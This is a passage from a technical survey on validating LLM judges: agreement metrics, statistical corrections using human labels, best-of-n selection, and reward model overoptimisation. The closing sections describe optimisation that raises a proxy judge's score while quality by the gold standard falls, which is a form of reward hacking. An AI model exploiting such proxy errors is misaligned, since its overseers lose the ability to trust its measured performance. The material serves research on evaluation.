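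| Commit messages, "why" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three models were significantly below the matched baseline on every task, including conciseness and fluency, and none consistently beat the original judges. But these results are for ratings, and they may be a poor guide to how well the same models choose between two responses. A model that scores every summary one point lower than people do would agree less with them on ratings but still pick the same winner in every pair. The models also used prompts that the original researchers had written for earlier judges.

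He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which gives more weight to items on which people agree. For each item, let D be the average distance between the judge's rating and people's ratings, C the average distance between two people's ratings, and R the expected distance between a random rating and people's ratings. The item's weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, and

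HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C).

HCA is 0 for random scoring and 1 for people. On preference pairs with three votes each, no ties and randomised positions, it simplifies to 2p − 1, where p is the judge's agreement with the voters on unanimous pairs. Pairs that split two to one get zero weight, because two of their voters differ two-thirds of the time, while a random choice differs from a voter's only half the time. In this setting, HCA therefore tests only whether the judge gets the clear cases right.

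### When both answers are acceptable

If a rating form doesn't let raters record an opinion, counting their votes more carefully can't recover it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study questions for which a single rater may find more than one answer correct. They compare forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer, with response sets, where the rater marks every reasonable answer.

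Their model links the two formats through the probability that a rater who accepts several answers picks a particular one when forced. An invented example shows why this probability matters. In a set of similar pairs, 40% of people find only A defensible, 20% find only B defensible, and 40% would accept either but toss a coin when forced to choose. Two judges give repeated verdicts on the same pairs. Judge X's opinions split in the same proportions as people's, but it always picks A when it finds both acceptable. Judge Y never accepts both.

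| | Only A | Only B | Either | Picks A when forced | Accepts A | Accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge X | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge Y | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Under forced choice, Judge Y matches people's 60% exactly and Judge X is off by 20 points, but Judge X matches perfectly when the comparison uses response sets. The forced choices alone aren't enough to discover this, because many different spreads of opinion produce the same 60%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the form has an option for every combination of acceptable answers. On a preference pair, a clearly defined tie option meets this condition. Without one, the 20 human ties in the earlier table of 200 pairs would have become votes for A or B.

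The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, using both formats. The models differed widely in how they handled answers they found equally reasonable. The format also changed which judge looked best. In a task on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers compared decisions based on response sets, Mistral Small came first and Claude's consistency with people was 30% worse. In a task on whether summaries were fluent, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one forced-choice measure, but using it would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

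These results depend on assumptions about which answers raters would accept, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers modelled the human response sets instead of collecting them. They varied the share of raters who chose the negative answer but would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had observed in the models. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until this share reached about 20–30%. The experiments therefore show that forced choice can select the wrong judge, but not how often it does.

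Response sets also leave the final decision to whoever uses the judge. One moderator may want to remove any comment with at least one reasonable toxic reading, while another may remove only comments that nobody would defend. When raters are forced to choose one answer, they have already decided such cases by their own preference.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the matched baseline into a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to use in place of people. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

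1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. Let ρ_f be how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and ρ_h how often the person's share is at least as high as the judge's.
4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
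5. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The recommended ε is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for people with some training and 0.2 for experts. Judges can be compared by their advantage probability, which is the average of ρ_f across the people.

GPT-5-mini's advantage probability of 0.841 in the persuasion study is less impressive than it sounds, because another participant would score about 0.78. A judge gets full credit for making the same choice as the excluded person, which another participant would do 56% of the time. In about half of the remaining 44%, that participant would be closer to the rest of the group than the excluded person was, and would also get credit.

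Most of GPT-5-mini's mistakes were probably on close pairs. The judge loses a comparison only when it sides with the minority and the excluded person sides with the majority. It sided with the minority on 28% of pairs but lost only 15.9% of comparisons, so the majority was only about 57% (0.159/0.28) on the pairs it missed.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. None passed on MT-Bench, the only set of paired conversations, although Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people there about as often as people agreed with one another. The best model on that dataset, GPT-4o, matched the experts' majority on 68% of items and had an advantage probability of 0.77. Failing the test doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person, because passing requires a statistically significant result. The MT-Bench comparison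 was also noisy, since each item had only about two expert labels.

Passing shows only that the judge is a reasonable alternative to hiring another person from the same pool, given the savings. Because of ε, the judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people in the pool, and a careless pool is easier to match than a careful one.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare for preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the panel's agreement before and after. If R is the panel's original Krippendorff's alpha, the judge may lower alpha by at most 0.1 × (1 − R), after allowing for sampling error.

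On MultiPref, a set of preference pairs, R was 0.28, so the limit was a drop of about 0.07. Agreement rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was added to the panel and fell to 0.24 when GPT-5.6 Terra was added. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The task mattered more than the model. On a dataset about persuasion, all 11 judges lowered agreement, from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18, and none passed. GPT-5-mini's good result on arguments about plastics may therefore not extend to other persuasion tasks.

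Omar and colleagues used one dataset of images with known labels to check whether the test selects accurate judges. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test can't detect errors that people and the judge share. It also means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that, as was the persuasion study, at 0.118.

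### Which human answer should count?

Omar and colleagues argue for keeping a single label for each pair because training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item. They think the judge should therefore preserve what annotators have in common. The alternative annotator test also rewards matching the majority, and Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under its rules always does so. This is sensible if minority votes are mostly mistakes. But if 60% of users consistently want short answers and 40% want long ones, a judge can get a perfect score without ever choosing what the 40% want.

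A judge could instead predict the spread of opinion. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates, for each pair, how strongly people lean towards one response and how likely a tie is, and separates both from the errors of individual raters. Some evidence suggests that a judge's confidence can track human disagreement. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, the two researchers agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% of those where it was most confident. If each researcher had picked the judge's preferred response with the probability the judge gave it, they would have agreed on 52% and 82%, respectively.

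Checking such predictions takes many votes, because three people will be unanimous 28% of the time even on a pair that divides the population 60 to 40. If voters can't declare a tie, the vote shares also mix real preferences with arbitrary picks between acceptable answers.

Neither approach settles whose opinions the labels represent. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares judges with expert and crowd labels on MultiPref, and every judge agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts'. The difference was smaller for the cleaner judges, and the required output format affected the results more than the choice of annotators did. Still, a developer who hired experts to validate a judge would report a lower agreement rate than one who hired crowd workers. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the relevant opinions were those of the users who had uploaded the data.

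Omar and colleagues found a similar problem within a single pool of annotators. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test drew on all annotators. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed, because the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Group tests need many labels, at least three per item from every group, and developers can't run them for every group that might disagree.

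A developer first has to decide whose preferences matter, because a majority and a spread of opinion are both properties of a particular group. If a product is aimed at one kind of user, that group's majority may be enough. For a general chatbot, a majority label is easiest to defend on pairs where most people agree, and a developer should be reluctant to train on a 51–49 split as if it were unanimous. He and colleagues recommend publishing each rater's scores, not just the pooled label. Other researchers can use the individual votes to calculate the majority, the spread or a matched baseline, but they may not be able to recover the measure they need from a summary.

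## Can a small set of human labels correct the judge?

A few hundred human labels can correct a judge's estimate of how often people prefer one system to another, but they can't correct its verdicts on individual pairs. Using the judge usually reduces the number of human labels needed by less than half.

### Why more verdicts don't remove the bias

In a made-up example, a developer wants to know how often people prefer system X's answers to system Y's. A judge has compared 10,000 pairs of answers and chosen X in 60% of them. People and the judge have both labelled another 260 pairs, drawn at random from the same pool. Ties are not allowed.

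| | Judge chose X | Judge chose Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose X | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| People chose Y | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 156 | 104 | 260 |

The margin of error on the judge's 60% is about ±1 point, and a million verdicts would shrink it to ±0.1. But this margin measures only how precisely the developer knows the judge's own preference rate. If the judge favours long answers and X writes longer ones, a million more verdicts will have the same bias.

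The judge chose X on 136 of the 160 pairs where people preferred X, so its sensitivity is 85%. It chose Y on 80 of the 100 pairs where people preferred Y, so its specificity is 80%. (The terms come from medical testing, and swapping the names of X and Y would swap the two figures.) If people prefer X at a rate θ, the judge chooses X at the rate

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

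| People prefer X | Judge chooses X | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39.5% | +9.5 |
| 50% | 52.5% | +2.5 |
| 61.5% | 60.0% | −1.5 |
| 80% | 72.0% | −8.0 |
| 90% | 78.5% | −11.5 |

The bias changes with the win rate, so it doesn't cancel out when the developer compares systems. If two systems beat Y 80% and 90% of the time, the gap between them is only 6.5 points by the judge's verdicts.

### The misclassification correction

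Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or 61.5%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that picks X equally often whichever answer people prefer. Dividing by J undoes the compression of the judge's scale but also enlarges the errors, to about one and a half times their size when J is 0.65 and ten times when J is 0.1.

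The developer also has to estimate the two error rates, which adds uncertainty. Let n be the number of judge verdicts, q₁ the sensitivity, measured on m₁ pairs where people preferred X, and q₀ the specificity, measured on m₀ pairs where they preferred Y. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

If the developer knew both error rates exactly, the margin of error would be ±1.5 points. Estimating them from 160 and 100 pairs widens it to ±7.2. The 10,000 verdicts contribute only 4% of the variance, so collecting more would barely narrow the margin.

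The developer could also ignore the judge and use only the human labels. People preferred X on 160 of the 260 labelled pairs, which gives the same 61.5% with a smaller margin of ±5.9 points. The correction removed the judge's bias, but the corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels alone.

Correcting the judge often works less well than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it has labelled a very large pool, both must exceed about 85% before the correction beats human labels alone, even when the two models being compared are evenly matched. If both are 90%, the correction helps for win rates between 17% and 83%. They measured seven judges against Chatbot Arena votes on pairs involving an old model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test,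 even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction removes bias on real votes. In a test on six models from the Arena, the researchers used 10% of the votes to measure GPT-4.1-mini's error rates and the rest to check the result. Over 100 random splits, the average bias fell to nearly zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

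*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) estimates the judge's average error directly instead of through two error rates. A choice of X counts as 1 and a choice of Y as 0. The estimate is the judge's mean on the large pool plus the average human-minus-judge difference on the labelled sample. In the example, people chose X on 61.5% of the sample and the judge on 60.0%, so the developer adds 1.5 points to the judge's 60% on the large pool and gets 61.5%.

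With N pairs in the large pool and m labelled ones, the variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/m,

compared with Var(human)/m for the human labels alone. Here Var(judge) is 0.240, Var(human) is 0.237 and Var(human − judge) is 0.169. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.240/10,000 + 0.169/260), or ±5.1 points, a little better than ±5.9.

When the pool is very large, the method gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone if Var(human − judge) is smaller than Var(human). Var(human) is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the share of pairs X wins. If the judge's errors favour X and Y about equally, Var(human − judge) is roughly the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree. The judge must then match more than 75% of the human labels if X and Y each win half the time, and more than 91% if X wins 90% of the time. The judges in DSArena matched about two-thirds of users' votes, so in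 a close contest the method would be less precise than the votes alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean on the pool − judge's mean on the sample).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is Cov(human, judge)/((1 + m/N) Var(judge)), which is 0.62 here. With that weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone, apart from the small error in estimating the weight.

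*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the misclassification correction fits the same formula with λ = 1/J. The methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the judge chooses X more or less often on the pool than on the labelled sample. The table shows what each method would estimate if the judge had chosen X on 57% of the pool instead of 60%, except in the last two columns, which use the original 60%.

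| Method | λ | Estimate at 57% | Margin in points | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 61.5% | ±5.9 | 260 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.62 | 59.7% | ±4.6 | 438 |
| Prediction-powered, original | 1 | 58.5% | ±5.1 | 351 |
| Misclassification correction | 1.54 | 56.9% | ±7.2 | 178 |

The misclassification correction changes the estimate most because it attributes the whole 3-point gap to people liking X less on the pool than on the sample. When the pool and the sample come from the same source, much of the gap is due to chance in which pairs people labelled.

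### The twofold limit

With the best weight, 260 human labels do the work of 438, a factor of 1.68. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can exceed a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. The proof assumes that people label a random sample and that the method uses only the labels, not the content of the answers. In the example, ρ² is 0.417 and the limit is 1.71, however many verdicts the judge gives.

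Their main result is that ρ² is at most one half, and the factor at most 2, if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's score. On an exam, the upper limit on agreement means the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, which is likely when the model is new and better than its predecessors.

On preference pairs, the score is the win rate. Always picking the overall winner would match the human labels at exactly that rate, so the condition covers any judge that does no better. If X wins 80% of the time and the judge matches 80% of the human labels, using the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

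In a close contest the condition usually fails, because agreement is higher than the win rate. The general limit still applies. If the contest is even and the judge's errors favour neither side, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate:

| Agreement with people | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| 67% | 1.13 |
| 75% | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.56 |
| 85% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.78 |
| 95% | 5.26 |

A factor above 2 therefore requires agreement above about 85%, which is hard to reach when each pair has a single vote. By the earlier estimate for MT-Bench, even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match only about 89% of votes, which gives a factor of 2.6 in an even contest.

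A ρ² of one half is also where the misclassification correction starts to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges in the Arena test by Lee and colleagues reached it at any win rate, so by this theorem none could have halved the number of human labels needed there.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4 as a judge of six models on MT-Bench, excluding ties. It was below 2 for all six, though close to 2 for some. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the limit exceeded 2 only when the leading models of 2024 graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge.

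A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any human labels. If people prefer X on 90% of pairs and the judge picks X on a random 90%, the two agree on 82%, but their choices have zero correlation and the judge saves no labels.

### Choosing which pairs people label

Leaderboards often ask people mostly about new systems or systems whose order is uncertain, rather than sampling at random. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt the prediction-powered method to this kind of sampling in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They divide each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair of systems, so that frequent match-ups don't dominate the ranking.

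One test combined 10,000 votes on ten models with judge scores for another 30,000 prompts. Adding the judge cut the squared error of the models' Bradley–Terry scores by 36%, about the same as collecting 1.56 times as many votes. The votes came from a reward model, not from people. If reward models share more errors with judges than people do, the gain with human voters would be smaller.

Another simulation measured how often each method could establish with confidence which model was best. Random match-ups did so in 38% of trials, and match-ups chosen to answer that question did so in 52%. Adding the judge raised the figure to 74%. Choosing the right pairs for people to label and using a judge can therefore both help.

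Ignoring how the pairs were chosen can make confidence intervals badly wrong. When most votes went to match-ups among the five leading models, the method from *PPI++* produced nominal 90% intervals that, for at least one pair of models, almost never contained the true difference. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if the chance of asking people about a pair of systems falls to zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate can't keep improving at the usual rate, even with an excellent judge.

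### Reusing old labels for a new system

Suppose the developer improves X, and people now prefer it to Y 80% of the time. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will choose X on 72% of pairs. With the old human labels, the misclassification correction gives (0.72 − 0.20)/0.65, or 80%, which is right. The original prediction-powered method adds the 1.5-point correction calculated from those labels and gives 73.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the misclassification correction because it needs only the two error rates to stay the same, not the win rate.

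Assuming that the judge's error rates stay fixed is a strong assumption for preference pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people far more often when the two models were very unequal, so a change in the win rate will often change the error rates too. If X improves to a true win rate of 80% and sensitivity and specificity both rise by 10 points, the judge will choose X on 78% of pairs. The old correction then gives 89%, which is much further from the true rate than the uncorrected 78%.

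Fiedler found a worse case in a test where judges marked exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting its verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

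Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The prediction-powered method with a tuned weight and separate labels did better, putting Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval still did not contain the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the J values, before reusing any labels. But this check needs human labels for every system, so using the judge saves less human labelling.

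*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimation, and one version of the method lets them vary between groups of outputs. That version needs enough human labels for each group.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, go further and place a new model that has no human votes at all. From older models, they learn how strongly each judge responds to differences in human preference and how features such as length sway it. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers the new answer are

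c × (difference in human scores) + (bias from the answers' features).

Suppose a judge picks the new model 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If the new model's longer answers account for 0.40 of this, 0.45 remains. With c at 0.8, the human score difference is 0.45/0.8, or 0.56, so people would prefer the new model about 64% of the time.

On Chatbot Arena data, this method estimated models' scores with the smallest error of the methods compared. But it assumes that the judge scores the new model's answers as it scored the old models' answers, apart from differences in the features the method measures. A judge biased towards models trained on its own text would violate this assumption unless the features captured that style. More verdicts from the judge also can't remove the uncertainty in the human scores.

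### Ties need a three-way correction

Sensitivity and specificity describe only two outcomes, so they don't account for ties. A developer can drop human ties from the labelled sample, but not from the large pool, because nobody knows which of those pairs people would call ties.

The simplest way to handle ties is to count each as half a win, as Sargent and colleagues do. Prediction-powered inference works with any numerical score, so it needs no other change. But the corrected average score doesn't distinguish a system that ties constantly from one that wins and loses equally often.

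Lee and colleagues extend the misclassification correction to several categories. To apply it to ties, the developer needs a three-by-three table of human and judge labels, like the earlier one with 200 pairs. There, the judge tied 40% of the pairs that people tied and 20% of the others. If people tie a share t of the pool, the judge's tie rate is 0.4t + 0.2(1 − t). A judge tie rate of 22% therefore implies a human tie rate of 10%, and each additional percentage point in the judge's rate raises the implied human rate by five points.

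The estimate moves five points for every point in the judge's tie rate because this judge barely distinguishes ties from other pairs. The 40% is also based on only 20 human ties, of which the judge tied 8. If it had tied 7, the estimate would have been 20% instead of 15%. The original prediction-powered method is steadier. On the sample, the judge tied 22% of pairs and people tied 10%, so the method subtracts 12 points from the judge's tie rate on the pool, and each extra point in that rate raises the estimate by only one point.

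### The individual labels stay wrong

The corrections change the total but not the individual labels. In the table of 260 pairs, people agreed with 87% of the judge's choices of X and 77% of its choices of Y, so the judge's verdict is still the best guess for any single pair. People would reverse about 1,700 of the judge's 10,000 verdicts, but the correction doesn't identify which ones.

This doesn't matter for a win rate, but it does for DPO, which trains on each label separately. A developer who wants better training labels has to use the human labels differently, for example to fine-tune the judge or to set a confidence cut-off below which people label the pairs.

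## Does high agreement make a judge safe to select or train on?

High agreement does not make a judge safe to select or train on, because an agreement audit only measures how the judge does on a fixed set of answers. Selection picks the answers the judge scores highest, and those scores are the most likely to be too high. Training produces new answers that raise the judge's scores, and the judge may be wrong about those far more often than it was in the audit.

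### How 80% agreement can bring no improvement

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to one prompt and a judge picks the one to use. Here is an invented example with five answers:

| Answer | Quality according to people | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

The judge orders eight of the ten pairs of answers as people do, so its agreement is 80%. Its only mistake is to overrate C, but that makes it pick C, which has a quality of 7, the same as the average for a random pick.

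Recovery measures how much of the possible gain a judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality)/(quality of the best answer − average quality).

Recovery here is (7 − 7)/(9 − 7), or 0%. A judge whose only mistakes were ranking C above B and E above D would also have 80% agreement, but its recovery would be 100% because it would pick A. Agreement counts every mistake equally, but only mistakes about which answer comes first affect selection.

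Selection also favours answers that the judge overrates. Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is then expected to be only 1 point better than the mean, with error making up the other point. Choosing from more answers raises both the expected winning score and the expected error in it. Errors of this kind make the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but the chosen answer is still better on average than one picked at random.

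### A best-of-four test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured recovery on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which developers might well accept as good enough. But its picks recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain and found the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

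Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. On some prompts all four answers were poor, and GPT-5's scores and the labels were both low. That agreement doesn't help anyone choose among the four answers. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The correlation of 0.27 within prompts therefore contributed only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that couldn't tell which of the four answers was better could still have had a correlation of 0.41.

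If quality and errors follow bell curves and no scores tie, expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, came close to this:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
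| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In the main test, ties help explain why recovery was 21% rather than 27%. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of the pairs tied. A tie forces a random choice, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 67.6% of the pairs that neither side tied, but agreement dropped to 55.2% when Landesberg counted GPT-5's ties as coin flips.

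An audit of preference pairs avoids differences between prompts, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Easy pairs can still inflate agreement. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to the original four for each prompt, agreement on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart.

The corrections for a judge's average error, described in the previous section, don't help with selection either, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same answer on top. Across the five judges in the table, this rescaling raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

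### Comparing answers directly

GPT-5 could often tell answers apart even when it gave them the same score. In a separate test, Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing ties.

| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties as coin flips | 60.5% | 80.6% |
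| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied but the labels favoured one answer. The direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on these ties. Its accuracy rose with the difference in quality between the two answers, from 66% for the smallest differences to 94% for the largest.

These recovery figures are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which raises the overall results. With four answers per prompt, recovery was lower when the judge compared every pair than when it scored each answer, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. These samples are too small to establish that direct comparison is worse, but the results are a reason to test a judge on the same number of answers it will choose from in use.

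### Where the reference labels came from

The labels in the main test probably came from a language model, not from people. Landesberg uses scores stored with the dataset and doesn't say who or what produced them. But *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to use the same prompts and the same five kinds of answer, and its reference labels were GPT-5's scores.

If the labels are the same, recovery in the main test measures how well a judge finds the answers GPT-5 scores highest. GPT-5.2's large lead over the other judges could then partly reflect its close relation to GPT-5.

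It would be strange for GPT-5's scores to have a correlation of only 0.47 with its own earlier ones. The scores attributed to GPT-5 may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, the judge in the earlier paper. Against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, nearly the same as in the main test. This explanation is a guess, but it and GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% in the small test are reasons not to treat 21.0% as a measure of GPT-5's ability. The lesson about correlation holds whichever model gave the scores.

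### A "gold" model in place of people

Choosing among four answers puts little optimization pressure on a judge. Studying stronger pressure requires quality labels for far more answers than people could label. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) solved this by using a model's scores to define which answers were good.

The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They set aside 10% of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used each proxy either to pick the best of n answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

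To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, relative to the original model, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, optimisation raises the proxy's score but lowers the gold score, which is known as overoptimisation.

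With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Answers per prompt | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In the experiments, the proxy's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. If it did so here, going from 150 answers to 60,000 would raise the proxy's score by 58% while the gold score fell by a third. A developer who saw only the proxy's score would think the answers were still improving.

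Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early.

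The random errors described earlier can't explain the fall, because they only reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even when answers are far too long. An agreement audit on ordinary answers wouldn't reveal this, because among those the longer answer is better.

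The gold model gives the same answer the same score every time, so careless or inconsistent labelling can't explain the fall. The experiment therefore shows that optimising against an imperfect copy of a standard can eventually make results worse by that standard. It can't show when people would start to prefer the earlier answers, because the gold model isn't a person and has its own errors. If optimisation exploits an error that the gold model and the proxy share, both scores will rise while people like the answers less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the labels and what people want, and warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

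### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the highest achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then picked from up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

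They first proved a limit for a simplified setting in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If K is much larger than log(pM), the data can't support the extra optimisation, which risks overoptimisation.

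In the experiments, the peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preferences. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and language model training to future work.

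Collecting fresh labels during training also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeated rounds of labelling and retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. These labels also came from a gold model.

### Does a held-back judge detect the decline?

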